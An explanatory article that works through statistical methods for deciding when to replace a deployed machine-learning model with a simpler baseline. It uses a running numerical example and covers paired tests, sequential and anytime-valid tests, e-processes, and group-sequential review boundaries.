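# Statistical rules for retiring a deployed AI system in favour of a simpler baseline

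## The choice an operator faces and why the data are noisy

Hospitals, lenders and technology companies use statistical models to make or guide routine decisions, such as which patient a nurse should see next or which loan application to turn down. An organisation that sets up such a system usually has more than one candidate. One may be complex, such as a neural network with thousands or billions of fitted numbers. Another may be simple, such as a fixed rule or a points score that staff can add up by hand. If the complex model does better on a set of test cases, the organisation deploys it and drops the simple one. The deployed complex model is the *incumbent*, and the simple alternative is the *baseline*.

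When a deployed AI system's results start to look poor, its operator must decide whether to *retire* it, that is, replace it with the simpler baseline. The evidence is often only a run of noisy weekly figures, and statistical rules differ in how much evidence they require.

Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu, is a well-known case of a system that a simple rule would have beaten. According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), its builders picked 45 variables out of 50 million queries, and in testing its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. It then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables, but the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.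 Google updated it twice more and shut it down in 2015. The paper compares its full run of predictions with a rule that predicts this week's share will equal the share in the latest official report. The rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. With the official figures as first published, before later revisions, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* reports that Google Flu Trends was not much better than another simple method, a straight line through the two most recent measurements, and over some periods was worse.

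The usual instinct is to repair a failing model, and Google repaired its model three times before giving it up. An operator who doubts a deployed model has four options. They can keep it and continue monitoring it. They can recalibrate it, adjusting its outputs so that, for example, about 20% of the cases with a stated risk of 20% turn out badly, while leaving the rest of the model alone. They can retrain it on recent data, which is the response most research on the subject assumes. Or they can retire it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) considers a slightly different set of options, in which the operator can continue, retrain, alert a human, or roll back. Rolling back here means restoring the previous version of the same model, which is a smaller step than falling back on a simpler one.

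*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 rubric from Google by Breck, Cai and colleagues, includes a test called "A simpler model is not better". They advise teams to regularly compare their model with a simple baseline, such as a linear model with very few features. They also surveyed several dozen Google teams and found that none of the rubric's 28 tests was in use at more than 80% of them.

### Three questions that operators run together

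An operator can ask whether the inputs have changed, whether the incumbent has become worse than it used to be, and whether it is now worse than the baseline. Only the third question bears directly on retirement, and a yes to either of the first two does not settle the decision.

Input changes, or *data drift*, are the easiest to check because doing so doesn't require true outcomes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) followed a model that reads chest X-rays for 14 conditions through the arrival of COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital group. A drift detector picked up the change in the images, with some delay. The model's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude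 that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. That seems right as a way to decide when to investigate, but the result is a warning against retiring a model because of a drift alarm alone, since this alarm was correct and the model still performed about as well as before.

Some input alarms are false. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases and on about 12 days with batches of 150, but almost never with batches of 250 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. This suggests that the problem is mostly the use of one popular index on small samples, rather than drift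 detection in general.

A decline from the incumbent's own past performance is more relevant, and much of the monitoring literature studies it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the usual approach of comparing the model's running loss with its expected loss under the conditions in which it was known to perform well. This comparison doesn't include the simpler baseline. If the cases have simply become harder, both models may have declined by the same amount, and retiring the incumbent would make performance worse.

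The size of a decline is also a poor guide. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, notes that with enough data a test will detect a fall from 95% accuracy to 94.99%, and he proposes raising an alarm only beyond a tolerable deviation. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, bases its threshold on sampling noise. With 1,280 cases, it counts a drop in accuracy as harmful only above roughly 4.8 points and labels anything smaller benign. That threshold is somewhat high because it comes from a worst-case bound. Even so, the rule would label a 4-point fall benign when it had erased a 3-point lead over a baseline.

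Somebody has to score both models to rank them. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools that flag hospital patients at risk of sudden deterioration, using 362,926 patient encounters at seven hospitals. NEWS, a points score that a nurse can work out without a computer, had an AUROC of 0.829, while the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the AI scores, had 0.808. The Epic index may never have been the better tool, so this result does not show that it had declined. If its performance had not changed, a monitor that compared it only with its own past would have found no problem. Another machine-learning model, eCART, beat both with 0.895, so the results are evidence against the Epic index but not against complex models in general.

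### A running example

The arithmetic here uses an invented example in which an operator receives 1,000 labelled cases a week, meaning cases whose true outcome is known. (In practice, outcomes may arrive months late or never.) The incumbent makes the decisions. The baseline runs alongside by *shadow scoring*, in which it processes the same live cases and the operator records its answers without acting on them. Each answer is either right or wrong. Exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, which are called *discordant* cases.

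| Share of cases | At selection | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81.5% | 79.5% |
| Incumbent alone right | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Baseline alone right | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Both models wrong | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| **Incumbent's accuracy** | **88%** | **84%** |
| **Baseline's accuracy** | **85%** | **85%** |

The incumbent, the more expensive model, began 3 points ahead and is now 1 point behind. That 1-point gap means ten extra wrong decisions a week.

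An operator who looks at a single week of 1,000 cases can score each case +1 if only the baseline is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.055 − 0.045 = 0.01, the 1-point gap. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, 0.10 − 0.0001 = 0.0999, so the standard deviation for one case is 0.316. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives the weekly average a standard error of 0.010, or 1 point.

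The noise in one week's comparison is therefore as large as the gap, so the incumbent will come out ahead in about one week in six even though it is the worse model.

### Why both models should score the same cases

The standard test for data of this kind is McNemar's, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It discards every case on which the models are both right or both wrong. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, those cases carry no information about which model is better, so the effective sample is the discordant cases alone. If the two models are equally accurate, each discordant case is like the toss of a fair coin. Write *b* for the number that only the baseline gets right and *c* for the number that only the incumbent gets right. The test statistic is

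z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a one-sided test at the 5% level declares the baseline better when z exceeds 1.645. A typical week after the drift brings 55 discordant cases in the baseline's favour and 45 against, so z = 10/10 = 1, well short. With 100 discordant cases the split would have to reach 59 to 41. A week's data will cross that line only about a quarter of the time.

How many cases would be enough? A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The required number is

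n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance / gap²

where 0.842 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. With the paired variance of 0.0999 and a gap of 0.01, n comes to about 6,200 cases, or a little over six weeks.

The operator could instead split the traffic and score each model on separate cases. The two models' per-case variances then add up to 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.262, and the same formula gives about 16,200 cases for each model, or 32,400 in total. At 1,000 labelled cases a week, that takes 32 weeks instead of six.

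The saving from pairing comes entirely from how often the models agree. According to *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the paired standard deviation depends on how often two models disagree on individual items, while the unpaired one depends on item difficulty. In the example, pairing cuts the requirement per model by a factor of 2.6, which is a little high but not unusual. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated the same ratio for 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard and found a median of 2.15, with the middle half between 1.60 and 2.75.

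Even with paired comparisons, detecting a 1-point gap takes many cases. Sadeghian and colleagues run a final check on a retrained model over 600 labelled cases, at a lenient false-alarm rate of about 16%. With 10% discordance, 600 cases can reliably detect only gaps of 2.4 points or more, and a 1-point gap would require 3,391. The original 3-point lead was much easier to establish, because fewer than 700 paired cases would be enough even at the stricter 5% level. An organisation can therefore choose the incumbent using an adequate test set and later find that the same number of cases provides almost no evidence about whether to switch back.

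All these figures assume that cases are independent, but real cases often are not. A system's errors tend to cluster, for example among patients from one ward or transactions from one merchant, so the figure of 6,200 cases is a minimum. Kotawala found that in four of nine neighbouring pairs near the top of another leaderboard, the gap was too small to detect with the number of questions used. After he allowed for questions clustering by subject, that rose to six of the nine.

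### False retirement and detection delay

The operator can retire an incumbent that is still the better choice, which is a *false retirement*, or keep using it to make decisions after it has become worse. *Detection delay* is the time between the incumbent becoming worse and the rule triggering its retirement. With the same data, any rule that makes false retirements less likely tends to lengthen the detection delay, and vice versa.

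Suppose the operator judges each week separately and retires the incumbent the first time the baseline leads by a set amount. The table illustrates the trade-off under this crude rule, giving average waits for the running example. The middle column covers the borderline case where the two models are equally accurate, so switching causes disruption without any gain. False retirements are rarer if the incumbent is still more accurate.

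| Lead required in one week | Average wait for a false retirement, models equal | Average detection delay, incumbent 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 2 weeks | just over 1 week |
| 1.65 points | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 points | 44 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 points | 14 years | 44 weeks |

A threshold of 1.65 points is equivalent to repeating the ordinary 5% test every week, and it leads the operator to retire a sound model about two and a half times a year. A threshold of 3 points almost eliminates that mistake but keeps the worse model in use for most of a year.

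An operator can make better use of the data by pooling the weeks. Pooling six weeks reduces the standard error from 1 point to about 0.4, but it also introduces a new problem.

### Repeated looks

A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the analyst runs it once. An operator who retests the accumulated data each week has a new chance of a false alarm every time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the figures for two equally good treatments and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The chance of at least one "significant" result is 14% after 5 tests, 19% after 10, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. It is 53% after 1,000 tests, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain.

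The chance of a false signal grows more slowly than it would with separate data (five independent tests would give 23%) because each look reuses most of the cases from the look before, but it never levels off. An operator who tests the running total every week takes about fifty looks in a year and has nearly one chance in three of a false signal in that time. In a two-sided test, some of those signals favour the incumbent. A one-sided 5% test, which detects only a lead for the baseline, gives a somewhat lower chance of a false signal, but that chance also keeps rising with each look.

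Testing after every case, as a live dashboard with a significance marker does, is worse. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated part of the 1969 paper for yes-or-no outcomes, applying a 5% test after each toss of a fair coin. About 26% of the runs had produced a false alarm by the 150th toss. Discordant cases from two equally accurate models behave exactly like those tosses, and in the running example 150 of them arrive in ten or eleven days.

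People look at results repeatedly, whatever the protocol says. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. The basic remedy is to decide the number of looks beforehand and make each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten looks at a level of 1.07% each keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Stricter tests take longer to detect that the incumbent really has become worse.

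### Why the winner looks worse afterwards

Part of an apparent decline can result from how the model was selected. A model's measured lead over the baseline is its true lead plus an error that depends on the test cases used. An organisation that deploys the highest-scoring model tends to choose one whose error was positive. On new cases the error averages zero, so the measured lead tends to shrink even without drift.

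The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a complex model on 1,000 cases, and all ten are truly as accurate as the baseline. Each measured lead has a standard error of about 1 point. If the ten errors were independent, the best version would lead by about 1.5 points on average, purely by chance. In practice the versions are similar and are tested on the same cases, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. The running example treats 88% and 85% as the true rates, but a real operator has only measured rates, so part of a measured 3-point lead may be luck.

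It is hard to know how much this happens in deployed systems. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* reviews 52 studies of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only about 40% of the studies tested the model on outside data, where performance dropped by 5 to 10 points. Outside data also involve different patients and record-keeping, so selection accounts for an unknown part of the drop. The evidence from Google Flu Trends is also mixed. Picking 45 variables from 50 million queries makes chance matches likely, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute its failure mainly to other causes, including training data with a regular winter peak and people searching for flu because it was in the news.

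The bias most distorts a comparison between the incumbent's current accuracy and its accuracy at selection, because the earlier figure is too high. A paired comparison on new cases avoids the bias because it does not use the old figure. An operator can introduce the opposite bias by starting a formal comparison because of three bad weeks and then counting those weeks as evidence. This selects for bad luck, just as the original contest selected for good luck. The count should start with the first case after the decision to run the comparison.

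## Testing continuously until the deployed model is shown to be worse

An operator with a live dashboard cannot list in advance every time they will check it, since some checks will follow unplanned events such as complaints. Advocates of continuous testing conclude that the false-alarm guarantee must hold at every check. The operator could then check after each case and retire the deployed model as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while the total chance of a false retirement stays below, say, 5% however long the monitoring lasts. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

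Ordinary tests exceed their stated false-alarm rate when they are repeated as data arrive, as Pocock's figures for repeated looks show. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary 5% test repeated after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of language-model evaluations from one dataset and 67% of those from another. An anytime-valid test on the same data stayed within its error limit.

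### Wald's test on the running example

Abraham Wald published the first test in this family, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It compares two exact hypotheses as the data arrive. In the running example, one hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate, so the baseline wins 50% of discordant cases. The other is that the incumbent is 1 percentage point less accurate, so the baseline wins 55%.

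The operator keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each discordant case, the operator multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. This multiplier is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 when the baseline wins and 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 when the incumbent wins. Other cases do not change the ratio.

The permitted error rates determine when to stop. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of retiring an incumbent that is equally good and a 20% chance of keeping one that is 1 point worse. They retire the incumbent if the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and clear it if the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives Wald's formula for the average number of observations. If the incumbent really is 1 point worse, the formula gives

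[0.2 × ln(0.21) + 0.8 × ln(16)] / [0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9)] = 1.906 / 0.00501 ≈ 381

The numerator is the average change in the logarithm of the ratio needed to end the test, and the denominator is its average change per discordant case. One case in ten is discordant, so the test needs about 3,800 cases on average, compared with about 6,200 for the fixed test with the same error rates. If the models are equally accurate, the average is about 2,700.

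According to *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026), Wald's test reduces the average sample size by 36% to 75%, and saves most when the permitted error rates are small. The 39% saving here is near the bottom of that range because the permitted chance of a miss, 20%, is high. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that, among all tests whose error rates are no higher, Wald's test has the smallest average sample size under both hypotheses.

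That proof covers only the two hypotheses named in advance, and an operator doesn't know how much worse the deployed model will be than the baseline. In a coin-tossing example in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses, while Wald's test needs about 139 on average. If the coin's bias is smaller than the tests assumed, the average for Wald's test rises to 234.5 tosses, and each test detects the bias only about half the time.

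The lower boundary is a bigger problem for monitoring. A deployed model that passes today may decline next month, so the operator has to restart the test each time the model passes. If the two models are equally good, each run takes under three weeks and has a 5% chance of ending in a false retirement. Over a year of restarts, the chance of at least one false retirement is about 60%.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

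Dropping the lower boundary and running a single test with no end date solves this problem. The theory behind the test is easiest to understand as a bet.

Wald's ratio also equals the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets 10% of their current money at even odds that the baseline will win each discordant case. These bets are fair if the models are equally accurate and unfavourable if the incumbent is better, so in both cases no rule for when to quit can raise the gambler's expected money above $1. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an *e-process*.

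Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that the chance of such a gambler's fortune *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the gambler always stops at $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would bring the average fortune above $1, which is impossible in a fair game.

The operator therefore retires the incumbent when the fortune reaches $20, and the chance of ever doing so wrongly is at most 5%. In a typical week after the drift, the baseline wins 55 times and the incumbent 45, which multiplies the fortune by 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵ = 1.65. Six such weeks turn $1 into about $20. The average wait is about 6,000 cases, close to the fixed test's 6,200. However, the fixed test misses the deficit one time in five and lets the operator check the results only once, while the open-ended bet will eventually detect a deficit of this size if it lasts.

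A *confidence sequence* extends the idea from answering a yes-or-no question to estimating the gap between the models. Each possible size of the gap has its own gambler, who bets that this value is wrong. At any moment, the interval contains the values whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. The gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

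### A test against the incumbent's own past

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used these tools to build an alarm for deployed models. The operator chooses a loss with a known upper limit, such as one that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's *risk* is its average loss, which in this example is its error rate. The alarm tests the hypothesis that the live risk exceeds the risk before deployment by no more than a tolerance, which is the increase the operator is willing to ignore.

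Neither risk is known exactly, so the method puts a bound on each. A held-out set of labelled cases gives an upper bound on the old risk. The set has a fixed size, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough. In simulations with 1,000 held-out cases, this bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. Live cases give a lower bound on the current risk, which comes from a confidence sequence because it must hold at all times. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk plus the tolerance. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so allowing each a 2.5% chance of error keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

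Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits, using a small neural network trained on clean images and a tolerance of 10 points. They fed the network clean or distorted images in batches of 50 and ran each condition 50 times. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digit within the frame consistently set off the alarm. A human reader would barely notice that shift. Motion blur and a zigzag drawn across the image look worse but did less harm. Five separately trained networks gave the same result.

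They also tested a model that gives each photograph a set of candidate labels and is designed to omit the right one at most 10% of the time. With a 5-point tolerance, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered the alarm. To simulate gradual drift, they raised the share of one class from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points every 200 cases, and the method consistently detected the harm. These experiments show that the alarm can ignore harmless changes. But the declines they tested were large and artificial, so the results reveal little about a model that has become only slightly worse than its rival.

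In the running example, if the tolerance were set at the incumbent's original 3-point lead, the alarm would almost never go off, even though the incumbent is now the worse model. With a further 2.5-point margin for uncertainty about the old error rate of 12%, the alarm would go off only on evidence that the live rate exceeds 17.5%, and the true rate is 16%. With no tolerance, the alarm would eventually go off, but it would not show which model is now better, because it compares the incumbent only with its own past.

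The same test can compare the deployed model with the baseline instead of with its own past performance. The operator can define the loss as the deployed model's error minus the baseline's error on the same case, and test whether the average loss is above zero. This comparison does not require an old risk, a held-out set or a tolerance.

### Comparing two forecasters directly

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed this kind of direct comparison. Two forecasters predict a series of events, and a scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The target is the average expected difference in score from the first event to the present. Around the observed average, Choe and Ramdas place an interval of the form

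observed average difference ± u(V) / t

where t is the number of events, V is a running total of the squared variation in the score differences, and u is a boundary that the accumulated error has only a small chance of ever crossing. The scores must have known limits. The method doesn't assume that conditions are stable, that the forecasters keep to one method or that the events resemble each other.

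The incumbent and the baseline each score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cases on which the models agree add almost nothing to V, so the method keeps the advantage of scoring both models on the same cases.

Choe and Ramdas test the *weak null*, that one forecaster has been no better than another *on average*, whereas some earlier work tests the *strong null*, that it has been no better *on any single occasion*. In Choe and Ramdas's example, a forecaster is slightly better than its rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A powerful test will reject the strong null because of the Sundays, even though the rival is the better choice overall. The same thing happened with real rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport. There was strong evidence that one method had beaten another at some point between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average. The weak null is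 the safer basis for deciding whether to retire an incumbent, because it would be a mistake to retire one for losing on one kind of day.

Their main demonstration compares win probabilities from FiveThirtyEight with those derived from Las Vegas betting odds for all 25,165 major-league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, computed as 1 minus the squared error of the forecast probability. At the end, the 95% interval for FiveThirtyEight's average advantage ran from −0.00265 to −0.00062, so the betting odds were better. The e-process for testing whether FiveThirtyEight was at least as good stood at 2,979, above the rejection threshold of 40 (rather than 20, because the test is two-sided).

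The gap was tiny, and the interval took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, to settle below zero. An operator with a small gap and few labelled cases can expect a similar wait.

In the running example, a 95% confidence sequence after 6,200 cases extends about 1.2 points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary interval. This uses a standard boundary from Choe and Ramdas and treats the sums as roughly normal. The sequence would typically take a little over nine weeks to exclude zero. The $1 bet took six weeks, but it tests for a difference in only one direction, and its stake suits a deficit of exactly 1 point.

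Late outcomes slow things further. If the true answer to one case arrives after the models have already predicted many others, the e-processes available to Choe and Ramdas are more conservative. (Some operators never learn most of the outcomes, a separate difficulty that a later section takes up.)

### Testing a replacement chosen in advance

The baseline is usually known before monitoring starts. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) uses this kind of knowledge to compare a model's probabilities for an outcome with a replacement set specified in advance. After each case, the operator divides the probability that the replacement gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the current model gave it. The running product of these ratios is an e-process if the current model is correct. Its logarithm is the replacement's cumulative lead on the log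 score, a standard measure that rewards forecasters for giving high probability to what happens. If the operator adds a lower boundary for rejecting the replacement, the procedure becomes Wald's test.

In Choi's simulations, the test performed worse when the replacement predicted the wrong size of change. Each run lasted 200 observations, and each simulation was repeated 5,000 times. When the replacement predicted the size correctly, the test confirmed the change in every run, after a median of 16 observations. When it predicted half the true change, the test still confirmed the change in every run, but the median rose to 23. When it predicted twice the true change, the test confirmed the change in only 82% of runs. When nothing had changed, the test falsely confirmed a change in 3.4% of runs.

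The $1 bet follows the same pattern. A 10% stake suits a 1-point deficit, but if the true deficit is half a point, the fortune doesn't tend to grow. With a 5% stake, the fortune would grow about a quarter more slowly against a 1-point deficit, though the test could also detect the half-point deficit. Operators who are unsure how large the deficit is should therefore stake less, or spread their money over several stakes, as Choi's mixture version does.

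Choi also offers a version with a tolerance, which compares a change large enough to act on with the largest acceptable change. In his simulations, it kept false confirmations below 5% for every acceptable change he tried. He warns that an alarm does not identify its cause, since a test built to detect greater variability in outcomes can also be triggered by a shift in their average.

His main test has a more serious weakness for retirement decisions, which he acknowledges in general terms. Its 5% limit applies only if the incumbent's probabilities are correct, and few models' are. Suppose an event happens in 3% of cases, the incumbent gives it a 1% chance and the baseline gives it 10%. The incumbent is wrong but still beats the baseline on the log score. Each time the event occurs, the running product grows tenfold, and two occurrences in the first 18 cases take it past 20. The chance of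 that is 10%, already double the limit. The weak null of Choe and Ramdas avoids this problem because it concerns which model scores better and doesn't require either to be right.

### When the assumptions fail

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, give strong evidence against trusting the label "anytime-valid". They attached an e-process monitor to systems that correct time-series forecasts as they run, using five real data streams that included weather, traffic and electricity. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have produced an alarm, but all 135 did. The same code gave a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data whose order carried no information.

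The monitor tested whether the scores were *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them was equally likely. Real data streams rarely are, because consecutive observations tend to be similar, as with hourly weather. Each forecast also covered 96 steps, so neighbouring outcomes overlapped almost completely. The alarms made things worse, because each one prompted the system to adapt more aggressively. In one case, this raised the final error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1.

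This result is a good reason to distrust any monitor whose null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, because something nearly always has. It does not count against the bounds of Choe and Ramdas, which do not assume exchangeability. Han and Qu recommend running the deployed code on data without drift and reporting how often it raises an alarm, which seems a sensible check for any of these methods.

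Dependence between cases still matters when comparing two models. Suppose one merchant sends 50 nearly identical transactions, of a type the baseline handles well. The Choe and Ramdas interval can correctly show that the baseline has done better on the cases that arrived, but most of that lead comes from one merchant who may never return. Choe and Ramdas note that their methods establish which forecaster has done better so far, and that predicting future performance takes further assumptions.

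### How a good history hides a decline

The strongest objection to continuous testing, which follows from that distinction, is that an average since launch includes all the weeks when the deployed model was better, and those weeks dilute the evidence that it has become worse.

Suppose the incumbent leads the baseline by 3 points for 26 weeks and then trails it by 1 point. Its cumulative lead of 26 × 3 = 78 point-weeks then shrinks by one a week, so its average lead since launch takes 78 weeks to fall to zero. A 95% confidence sequence would typically need about 40 more weeks to exclude zero and show that the incumbent has been worse on average, which is 118 weeks after it fell behind. At ten extra wrong decisions a week, the incumbent would make nearly 1,200 extra mistakes in that time.

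The simple $1 bet does even worse. In a typical good week, the baseline wins 35 times and the incumbent 65, so the gambler loses 97% of their money. After 26 such weeks, the gambler would need about 188 bad weeks to reach $20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method has the same flaw when conditions drift, because it then tracks the average risk since launch. Choe and Ramdas's simulations show the effect of a reversal. One forecaster led between rounds 2,000 and 6,000, and the e-process in its favour grew large. The other then took the lead, and the evidence for the first gradually disappeared over the next 4,000 rounds.

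The tests are still valid, but they measure whether the baseline would have been the better choice since launch. An operator deciding whether to retire the deployed model needs to know which model is better now.

### Restarts, windows and what they cost

The simplest solution is to start a new comparison when the operator suspects a problem, and count only the cases that arrive afterwards. This excludes the earlier good results, so a 1-point deficit takes about six weeks to detect. But each new comparison has its own 5% chance of error, so an operator who does this ten times with equally good models has up to a 40% chance of a false retirement.

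If a test restarts automatically, nobody has to suspect a problem first. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses automatic restarts to monitor credit-risk models. A test that restarts with its full error allowance each time is in effect a changepoint detector, which belongs to a separate family of rules, and it loses the lifetime guarantee against false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that if a new 5% test begins at every case, theory guarantees only that the first false alarm will take at least 20 cases on average.

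The test can restart and keep its guarantee. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) relies on the fact that a weighted sum of e-processes is also an e-process. The gambler divides the original $1 among many future start dates, places a new bet on each date, and raises the alarm when the combined fortune reaches $20. Bets that start after the model declines carry no losses from the weeks when it did well, but each begins with only a small share of the dollar and so must grow by a larger factor to reach $20.

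The gambler can also protect their money by betting nothing while the incumbent is ahead and raising the stake when the baseline starts to win. However, the bets then test the strong null, so the gambler's success shows only that the baseline was better at some time, which is the weakness that Choe and Ramdas identified.

Windows discard old data altogether. A window must be long enough to detect the deficit that matters. In the example, four typical bad weeks turn $1 into only $7.40, so a four-week window would usually miss the decline however long it lasted. An operator could instead place a new bet every 13 weeks with a 1.25% error limit for each, which keeps the total within 5% a year. The fortune must then reach $80, which takes about nine weeks if the decline starts with a window. If the decline starts a week or so later, the early good results prevent detection until the next window,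 and the delay grows to about 21 weeks.

The table compares these rules after 26 good weeks, assuming that every week brings its expected counts.

| Rule | Weeks from decline to alarm | Limit on false retirement |
|---|---|---|
| One bet since launch | 188 | 5% ever |
| 95% confidence sequence since launch | about 118 | 2.5% ever |
| New bet each quarter | 9 to 21 | 5% a year |
| New bet each week, with shares that shrink over time | about 19 | 5% ever |
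| New bet each week, with equal shares for one year | about 12 | 5% in the first year |
| One bet that happens to start on the day of the decline | 6 | 5% ever |

The shrinking shares are proportional to one over the square of the week number, so they add up to $1 however long the monitoring lasts. This rule takes about 13 weeks longer than a bet that starts on the right day, which means roughly 130 extra wrong decisions. That delay seems acceptable for a guarantee with no end date. An operator who expects to replace both models within a year can use equal shares and shorten the delay by seven weeks.

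## Testing at scheduled reviews with a fixed error budget

Most organisations decide whether to replace a system at scheduled meetings, perhaps once a quarter. An operator who can act only at those meetings gains little from a guarantee that holds after every case, and the guarantee slows detection. The usual alternative is group-sequential testing, in which the operator plans a few reviews in advance, sets a total false-alarm probability across them, and at each review tests all the cases so far against a stricter threshold than an ordinary test would use.

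The method comes from clinical trials, which can harm patients if they stop too late and mislead doctors if they stop too early. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), a monitoring committee of three to nine outside experts usually meets once or twice a year to review the interim results and advise the trial's sponsor, who almost always accepts the advice.

### Pocock's boundary and O'Brien and Fleming's

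Suppose the operator plans quarterly reviews, each adding 13,000 labelled cases, of which about 1,300 are discordant. If the incumbent is 1 percentage point worse from the start, the baseline gains about 130 *net wins* (discordant cases won minus those lost) a quarter. The McNemar statistic then averages 130/√1,300 = 3.6 at the first review and 260/√2,600 = 5.1 at the second.

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every review should use the same threshold. For four reviews and a total error of 2.5%, the threshold is z = 2.36. Standard tables use 2.5% for a one-sided test, which is half the 5% in the earlier examples. If two models are equally accurate, the test statistic has a 0.91% chance of crossing the threshold at any one review. Because the reviews share data, the chance of crossing it at least once in four reviews is 2.5% rather than 3.6%.

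In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts high and falls with each review. At review *k* of four, it is 2.024 × √(4/k). In the running example, this means retiring the incumbent at any review where the baseline is at least 146 net wins ahead.

| Review | Labelled cases | Average z if incumbent is 1 point worse | Pocock threshold (net wins) | O'Brien-Fleming threshold (net wins) |
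|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 3.6 | 2.36 (85) | 4.05 (146) |
| 2 | 26,000 | 5.1 | 2.36 (120) | 2.86 (146) |
| 3 | 39,000 | 6.2 | 2.36 (147) | 2.34 (146) |
| 4 | 52,000 | 7.2 | 2.36 (170) | 2.02 (146) |

Pocock's rule retires the incumbent at the first review 89% of the time. O'Brien and Fleming's rule does so only 33% of the time, but has retired it by the second review 99% of the time. The average delay is about 14 weeks under Pocock's rule and 22 weeks under O'Brien and Fleming's, and the longer delay results in roughly 75 more wrong decisions.

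Trial statisticians nevertheless prefer O'Brien and Fleming's rule, and according to the University of Washington lecture, Pocock himself recommends against his own. One reason is that early results deserve less trust, because staff may still be learning the protocol. The other is that Pocock's rule can require a larger sample. SAS's software manual, *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, compares the two designs for four reviews and 90% power. Pocock's may need up to 18% more data than a single test at the end, and O'Brien and Fleming's up to 2% more. If the effect is real, though, Pocock's design stops sooner on average, after 70% of the single test's sample compared with 77% for O'Brien and Fleming's.

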